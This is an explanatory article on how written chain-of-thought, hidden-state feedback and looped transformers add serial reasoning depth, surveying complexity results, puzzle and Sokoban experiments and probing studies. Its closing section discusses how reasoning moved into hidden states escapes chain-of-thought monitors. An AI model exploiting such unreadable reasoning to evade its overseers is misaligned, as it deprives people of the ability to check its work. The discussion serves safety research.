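Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about self-reference and the mind. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, Kim asked him how language models had affected his view of human thought. He said he was surprised that these systems are all feedforward, because he would never have expected depth from a network whose neurons fire in only one direction. He added, "that just shows that I'm naive."

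A comment on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post about the interview, replies that a transformer behaves like a recurrent network when it reads its own output back. The commenter cites a 2020 paper on linear attention, but the loop through text exists with any kind of attention. Hofstadter's description is accurate for each token, but not for an answer of several hundred tokens. When a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token, none of its output returns as input.

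A model with a single lookup layer can solve the pointer task by writing 4, 2, 7, 5, 3, 8, looking up the last number at each step. Writing adds serial depth because it carries a result from the top of the network back to the first layer. A model also stores keys and values for earlier tokens, but information only moves upward within a pass. The lower layers therefore cannot directly read what the upper layers computed for the previous token, as Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *T2MLR*.

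How much a model gains depends on how much it writes. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a transformer can recognize all regular languages if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length. With polynomially many steps, it can solve any problem in $\mathsf{P}$, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, though this again requires precision that grows with $\log n$. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) shows that with fixed precision, written steps don't help on some tasks.

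In 2023, Feng and colleagues proved such a gain for arithmetic and equations. As *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) summarizes the result, a transformer of constant size can solve these tasks by writing out the steps, whereas a fixed-depth model that answers immediately would have to grow faster than any polynomial. The proof assumes that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are different, as *How Far Can Transformers Reason* (2024) notes. The models that Feng and colleagues trained were less general than the theory allows. After training on expressions with up to 15 numbers, the models could handle 18 but not many more.

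He and colleagues tested whether the content of the written steps matters. Small transformers that wrote the running product after each element of $A_5$ were always right, for up to 128 elements. When the researchers replaced the written products with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that wrote only every $k$-th product also did no better than guessing. A four-layer network can track about 30 elements in one pass, so depth cannot explain this second failure. These models apparently didn't learn to do several steps at once.

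The same caution applies to their test of larger models, which posed the $A_5$ problem as a series of rotations described in words. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the four-step problems with its full written reasoning, and no model exceeded 3% without it. But four steps are well within reach of a deep network, and the models also failed on a group whose problems can be solved by counting. On MATH-500, replacing the reasoning with filler lowered open reasoning models' accuracy by 52 to 60 points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, which suggests that the final pass mostly finds an answer already in the text.

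### Feeding back hidden states

A token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries at most about 16 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold about 65,000. Coconut, short for chain of continuous thought, uses this larger capacity. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's hidden state becomes its next input without first being converted to a token.

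In the pointer task, one hidden state could hold the entire two-hop table and the next could hold the four-hop table, so a wide enough model would need three steps. Writing out the two-hop table alone would take eight tokens, more than the six needed to follow the pointers in text.

Xu and Sato compare three kinds of feedback. A written step appends one token, a Coconut step passes on a hidden state, and a pass of a looped transformer recomputes the states of all positions. They prove that with about $\log^k n$ Coconut steps or looped passes, a model can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, the class solvable by circuits with depth proportional to $\log^k n$. With the same number of written steps, it can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$.

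The pointer task shows why a short text adds so little. There are $8^6 = 262{,}144$ possible lists of six numbers from 1 to 8, and a wide, shallow circuit could check all of them at once, testing whether each number follows from the one before it in the table. Only 4, 2, 7, 5, 3, 8 would pass. There are only polynomially many texts of about $\log n$ tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a circuit in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can check them all in the same way, without any writing. The method fails for long texts, whose number grows exponentially with length, and for hidden states, which have too many possible values.

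According to *To CoT or To Loop* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues showed that a looped transformer with $T$ passes can simulate $T$ steps of written reasoning. Looping is therefore at least as powerful per step as written reasoning on problems with one right answer and no random choices.

Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on tasks that allow parallel shortcuts:

| Task | Loop, 4 passes | Loop, 8 passes | Text, 8 steps | Text, 64 steps |
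|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products of 64 group elements | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Edit distance between strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

The loops needed far fewer steps than written reasoning, although 64 written steps gave the best result for edit distance. Each pass through a loop does much more work than a written step, because it updates every position instead of adding one. Xu and Sato argue that a pass and a written step take similar time, since modern hardware can process all positions in parallel. Their theorems let the network's width grow with the input and allow a different model for each input length, whereas a real model has fixed weights.

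### The conjectures behind the limits

The constructions in these papers hold unconditionally, but most of the claims about what transformers can't do depend on complexity classes being different:

$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{NL} \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^1$$

$\mathsf{L}$ contains the problems that a machine can solve with about $\log n$ bits of memory and no guessing. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ equaled $\mathsf{NC}^1$, shallow circuits could compute $A_5$ products of any length, and He and colleagues' limit for that problem would no longer hold. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ equaled $\mathsf{TC}^1$, the gap between $\log n$ passes and $\log n$ written steps would also disappear.

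In October 2026, AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, mentions the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned the time needed to solve hard logic problems, and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns approximate solutions. The transformer results depend on neither. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses a more closely related result, the proof that $\mathsf{L} = \mathsf{RL} = \mathsf{BPL}$, which means that random choices don't help a machine with logarithmic memory. This proof doesn't determine whether guessing helps such a machine ($\mathsf{L}$ against $\mathsf{NL}$) or whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ differs from $\mathsf{NC}^1$, so the conjectures behind the transformer results are still neither proved nor refuted.

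Xu and Sato's one result in favor of text needs a more doubtful assumption. A model that writes its steps can choose tokens at random, so it can estimate a quantity by sampling. For example, it could try random settings of a set of switches to estimate how many settings satisfy a rule. Xu and Sato assume that some counting problems have efficient randomized approximations but no efficient deterministic ones, and conclude that hidden steps without sampling cannot match text on them. But many theorists expect that randomness adds no power to polynomial-time computation, in which case such problems wouldn't exist. Hidden reasoning can also use random choices, as the model of Grau García and colleagues does.

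### Hidden feedback in language models

Cai and colleagues add a loop between tokens to an ordinary transformer. After each token, the model saves the state from a middle layer and mixes it into an earlier layer for the next token. The loop also runs while the model reads its prompt, so serial depth grows with every input token, whereas written reasoning adds depth only once the model starts to write.

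They tested this with a task in which the model has to track the product of up to 32 permutations of five objects and, after each one, look up the current product in a random dictionary given in the prompt. A four-layer transformer can look things up but struggles to track the product, while an LSTM can track it but has to store the dictionary in a fixed-size state. Both failed, whereas the combined model, with the same number of parameters, was nearly perfect at the lengths it was trained on, though less accurate on longer sequences.

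Adding the loop to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters and training it briefly on mathematics gave an accuracy of 39.9% on GSM8K, compared with 35.8% after the same training without the loop. On MATH-500, the loop raised accuracy from 12.8% to 18.0%. In use, it adds at most about 8% to the computation per token. Training is harder because each state depends on the one before it, so the model can't simply process all tokens in parallel. Cai and colleagues approximate the loop by recomputing all the saved states together 16 times, and they backpropagate through only four of these rounds.

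Grau García and colleagues drop the left-to-right order. Their model starts with 64 hidden slots and updates them all at once in two passes through the same transformer. It then samples a final vector for each slot and writes its answer as ordinary text. On four code-writing benchmarks it averaged 63.6%, compared with 63.2% for a version of the same base model trained to write out its reasoning. Its reasoning phase was also about 42 times faster. In a simpler version of the design, accuracy peaked at three passes.

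Long reasoning barely helps a model of this size on these benchmarks. A version trained to give only the answer scored 62.7%, within a percentage point of both. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a few parallel updates can replace a long written computation.

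## Whether repeated steps amount to reasoning

Having enough serial depth for a problem does not mean that a network solves it step by step. Iterative reasoning, in a sense that experiments can test, has three marks:

1. Each step uses the result of the previous one.
2. Harder problems take more steps.
3. Extra steps solve problems harder than any in the training data.

The parity loop has all of these properties. Its fourth step uses the state it reached after three bits, it takes 1,000 steps to process a string of 1,000 bits, and a loop that learned the rule from short strings also works on long ones. The network that subtracts a twelfth of its input in each of four blocks also builds on its previous result, but it takes four steps for every input, and adding a fifth makes its answer worse.

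A better score from extra steps is weaker evidence of reasoning, because repeating a block can lower the loss just by making a network more confident in answers it already favors. Le and colleagues add that a gain from more passes shows extrapolation only if the model runs for more passes than it did in training.

### Training on small problems and testing on large ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones. The simplest task is to compute the running parity after each bit of a string. In the others, the network marks the shortest path through a maze or finds the best move in a chess puzzle. The network receives the whole problem at once. One version of the network stacks distinct residual blocks, and the other repeats a single block of four layers. Neither uses normalization, so the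 repeated block applies the same function every time.

After training on 32-bit strings, repeating networks with 48 layers' worth of computation solved 35% of 40-bit strings, compared with 23% for networks with distinct layers. With more passes than in training, the repeating networks solved over 90% of the harder strings at best. Even networks with up to 528 distinct layers solved at most 53% of 40-bit strings and 27% of 44-bit strings.

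The outputs after each pass show how the repeating networks reached their answers. In a typical example, the network settled the earliest bits of the string first and worked toward the end, as a simple program would. In a maze, the network had marked two routes from the start after four passes and only the correct one after seven. After nine passes, a few pixels were wrong again.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this kind of decline overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. They gave the block the original problem again on every pass, as Huginn does. They also changed the training so that the network first runs for a random number of passes, and the loss then rewards it for improving the resulting state within a random number of further passes. This prevents the block from learning behavior that works only on a particular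 pass, such as the fifth.

| Task | Trained on | Tested by Schwarzschild and colleagues | Tested by Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 32 bits | 40 and 44 bits: over 90% at best | 512 bits: 97% |
| Mazes | 9 × 9 | 13 × 13: over 70% at best | 59 × 59: 97%; 201 × 201: 74% |
| Chess puzzles | the 600,000 easiest | 100,000 harder ones: small gain from extra passes | 100,000 harder ones: 4% gain from the two changes |

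Training used at most 30 passes, but the 512-bit strings took about 200 and the 201 × 201 mazes took 2,000. On 100 of the largest mazes, 20 solutions had a single wrong pixel, and none had more than seven. Without the repeated input, the networks solved only a handful of the 512-bit strings and none of the 59 × 59 mazes.

Part of the link between problem size and number of steps comes from the network's design. Each pass consists of five layers of small filters, which together carry information at most five positions along the string. The last output for a 512-bit string therefore can't depend on the first bit until about 100 passes have run, whatever the network has learned. But this limit can't explain why the repeating networks did better, since Schwarzschild and colleagues' comparison networks with distinct layers could carry information far enough for their test strings and still failed.

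Bansal and colleagues also tested whether later steps build on earlier ones. They let a network compute the running parities of a 48-bit string, then flipped one input bit. The network corrected its output, and the correction time decreased linearly the later the flipped bit came in the string. A flip changes every running parity after it, so we would expect this if the correction travels along the string. In another test, they replaced the state for one maze with the state for a different maze after 50 passes. The network returned to the solution of the maze it was still receiving as input. The loop therefore computes from both its state and the problem, and it can recover from a wrong state.

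A network can succeed far beyond its training sizes without having learned a rule that works at any size. One variant, whose training loss gave more weight to later passes, solved over 99% of the training mazes and 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes, but no 59 × 59 mazes. Chess results are harder to interpret because the board can't be made larger. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead used the difficulty ratings that puzzles get from human players, which they concede may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

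### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving them a model of the game's rules. Their best-known agent has three recurrent layers. It runs all three layers three times before each move, reuses the same weights each time, and keeps its state from move to move. It solved 99% of new levels at the standard difficulty. A large residual network solved 96%, and a value iteration network, which has a planning loop built in, solved 56%.

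Guez and colleagues then forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, so the agents gained only computing time. They solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent of the same design and measured a gain of 4.7% from six such steps, with a slight decline after 16. The shortest solutions were longer for levels that the agent solved only with more waiting, so harder problems needed more steps. But the waiting time did not correlate with the number of positions a standard search program has to examine.

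The agent uses the extra time to work on a plan that researchers can read from its state. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on this state to predict whether a box will leave each square and in which direction. A similar probe predicted the agent's own route. These predictions became more accurate over 15 extra repetitions of the network. To check that the agent uses the plan, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and edited the state so that the plan followed the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the edit concerned its own path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned a box. With random edits of similar size, it took the long route in at most 34% of cases.

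Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Editing the agent's state to change a box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49% of cases on average. At least one of the three other directions worked in 83% of cases. Once the editing stopped, the agent usually returned to a better plan, which suggests that it keeps checking the plan against the board.

They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. At the start of such a circle, the plan was less accurate than at the same point in other levels (a score of 51% against 68%), and it then improved faster. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with a less heavily penalized "do nothing" action, it replaced many of the circles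 with waiting. Reinforcement learning had thus taught the agent to use extra steps in the environment to get more passes through its recurrent loop.

The evidence for extrapolation is mixed. Guez and colleagues' agent trained on levels with four boxes and lost only 3.5% in performance on levels with seven. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of their agent, which accepts only 10 × 10 boards, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. On simple zigzag corridors, it solved every size up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, however long it waited.

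The two groups that probed these agents disagree about what kind of planning this is. Bush and colleagues describe it as a search that extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, and they show examples of the agent dropping a blocked route. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the agent compares the values of several plans and found none. They think it may improve a single plan using learned rules of thumb. Both accounts are compatible with iterative reasoning, which doesn't require comparing alternatives.

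Planning also doesn't require a loop. Both groups found plans inside residual networks that play Sokoban. These networks compute the same output from the same board every time, so waiting can't help them. Repeating layers also wasn't always the best use of computation. An agent with nine distinct layers per move learned more slowly than one with three layers run three times, but it eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for the repeated layers.

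### Small recursive models for puzzles

In 2025, two small looped networks attracted attention for their scores on logic puzzles. The one in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) has 27 million parameters and two transformer modules with separate states. The low-level module updates its state several times for each update of the high-level one. The network's Sudoku training set had only 1,000 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require finding a rule from a few examples, the network scored 40.3%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026).

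*Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which cast doubt on the hierarchy as the reason for this success. It uses one network $f$ with two layers and at most 7 million parameters. The network keeps a working state $z$ and an answer $y$, and receives the puzzle $x$ again and again:

$$z \leftarrow f(z,\; y + x) \;\text{ several times}, \qquad \text{then } y \leftarrow f(y,\; z)$$

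This smaller model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 85.3% on 30 × 30 mazes. A version without attention solved 87.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

However, the comparison changed more than the hierarchy. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), the Tiny Recursive Model also averages its weights during training, which reduces overfitting, and backpropagates through more of the intermediate states. More direct evidence comes from a variant of the tiny model with additional working states, which is closer to a hierarchy. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that this variant solved only 77.6% of the Sudoku puzzles. The paper also describes a simpler model without the separate answer state, $y$. The model's designers suspect that $y$ helped only by giving the network access to earlier steps, so they instead add a fixed summary of the earlier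 state to every update.

These ablations leave repetition as a plausible source of the gains, but the benchmarks don't test all the marks of iterative reasoning. Every Sudoku has 81 cells, and every maze in the set is the same size, so a high score doesn't show that the loop can solve larger problems with more passes. The Tiny Recursive Model also trained on more data than the figure of 1,000 puzzles suggests, because its training included 1,000 shuffled versions of each. On ARC-AGI, it is hard to test even whether each step uses the previous one. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) limits its experiments that alter internal states to Sudoku and mazes, because the ARC tasks are too varied to give interpretable results.

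Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that recursive models of this kind can lose accuracy or fail completely when they are made larger. Their attractor model, which solves for the end state of its loop, improved with size. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it solved 91.4% of the hard Sudoku puzzles and 93.1% of the mazes.

### Chains of facts in looped transformers

Questions that chain facts together have a known sequence of correct intermediate steps, which puzzles rarely have. Finding "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" requires identifying John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono, and each lookup is called a hop. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts of this kind. The models had to memorize the facts and answer with a single token, so they couldn't write down intermediate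 results.

The first experiment used 40,000 facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-hop training question. A model that repeated a block of four layers learned to combine even these facts. An ordinary model with eight distinct layers, which does as much computation as two passes through the block, never did, however long it trained. Its internal states represented the correct middle entity, but it failed at the second hop. Kohli and colleagues explain that the second lookup happens in deeper layers, where training did not push the ordinary model to store those facts. In the looped model, every pass can use the same stored facts.

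In the second experiment, which tested longer chains, Kohli and colleagues trained models on up to 12 hops and then ran them for more passes than in training. The model trained with six passes could then answer questions of up to 14 hops, and the one trained with eight passes could answer up to 19. When run for only as many passes as in training, all the models struggled with questions that had more hops than they had trained on. When the models stopped only once their prediction was stable and confident, they used more passes on average for questions with more hops.

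The extrapolation has a limit. In every model, the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor grew with each pass up to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Re-injecting the input prevented overthinking in the maze networks but did not prevent the decline here. Training with a varying number of passes slowed the decline.

Neither of these results shows directly that each pass continues from the previous pass's result. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inside the Loop* with the pointer task. The prompt lists the links of a cycle of 16 numbers in random order, and the model has to follow up to 15 of them from a given start. They compared a block of four layers run eight times with a network of 32 distinct layers, which has eight times as many parameters. The table shows how many of five training runs learned the task.

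| Learning rate | Four layers, eight passes | 32 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The ordinary network can therefore represent a solution, but training finds it under fewer conditions than with the looped network. With a cycle of 32 numbers, both kinds of network did badly. One of three looped models learned six hops, and no ordinary model learned more than the first hop.

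Linear probes then showed that, in most of the looped models, the numbers on the path became readable in the state one after another, in the right order. With 16 passes for eight hops, most models advanced by about one hop per pass and finished early, but with only four passes they made several hops in each. Training therefore determines how much reasoning happens in a pass.

The 32-layer network reached the same answers differently. In a four-hop example, the probes could not read any number after the start in the first 25 layers, but all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. The probes read only the position just before the answer, so the network may have done useful computation elsewhere in the text. When Sesodia and colleagues added a loss at three intermediate layers, the ordinary network also learned to produce the numbers in order, though at uneven intervals. This is some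 of the clearest evidence on the 2016 claim. A residual network trained on a task that suits a loop need not develop the loop's sequence of steps, even if it has the same depth and gets the right answers.

To test whether the looped model uses the readable numbers, Sesodia and colleagues swapped states between two runs that had the same links but different starts. When they made the swap at the second pass or later in two of three models, or at the sixth or later in the other, each run always finished with the other run's answer. In a stricter test, they swapped states between runs with different links. If the state held only the current number, the model should continue from that number along its own links. Only one of five models did so, which suggests that the state also carries other information about the prompt. These models also receive a signal for the pass number. Sesodia and colleagues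 did not test whether extra passes extend the path, so their results concern the use of earlier steps more than extrapolation.

### Reading the hidden steps

A written chain of thought can be checked line by line. Whether the passes of a loop can be read this way depends on the model and the method. The logit lens is the easiest method because it uses the model's own output layer and needs no training. According to Sesodia and colleagues, Lu and colleagues applied it to Huginn in 2025 and found little evidence of a chain of thought in which each pass adds a step.

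Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, got a similar result on a model trained like those of Kohli and colleagues, with the same number of entities, relations and layers in the block. The right answer typically became the top prediction after one pass for questions of one or two hops, after two passes for three to five hops, and after four for nine or ten. The switch was abrupt, with the gap between the two highest scores typically changing by 6 to 8 units in that pass and usually by 0.2 or less in the others. The intermediate entities never became readable through the output layer, at any pass or number of hops. Lam-Muir compared two training runs that started from the same random seed, so the pattern may differ in other runs.

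The model may not compute the missing intermediate steps, or the output layer may not show them. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, the logit lens showed every hop in only one training run for each number of passes, while trained probes could read the hops in most runs. The steps existed in a form that the output layer did not translate into words. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the result on Huginn. They also mention that Huginn was trained with a varying number of passes, and on ordinary text, where most intermediate steps have no known right answer.

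Developers can train a loop so that its states are readable. Le and colleagues describe RELAY, which trains successive states to predict the steps of an annotated solution. This requires annotated solutions, and a model whose states predict the steps might still reach its answer another way. Swapping states, as in the pointer task, is one way to check for this.

### Ordinary models within a single pass

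Ordinary language models have no hidden loop to extend, so the evidence about them is different. Kohli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such models can chain two facts, looking up the first in shallow layers and using the result to look up the second in deeper ones. But the facts for the second lookup must be stored in late enough layers, and their own ordinary models failed to learn this arrangement for new combinations.

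The idea that ordinary models use more of their depth on harder problems has less support. Csordás and colleagues found no such trend for math problems or for chains of facts. No one can test extrapolation in the same way, because an ordinary model can take extra steps only by writing text.

This difference matters for oversight, because a monitor can read written reasoning but can't yet read hidden states reliably. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models solve more and more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that no other method of oversight can yet fully replace reading it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that the ability to solve problems this way closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Built-in loops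 could move still more of the reasoning out of the text. The experiments on looped models suggest that probes could recover some of it, but Sesodia and colleagues needed the correct number at every hop to train theirs, and for most real problems nobody has the correct intermediate steps.
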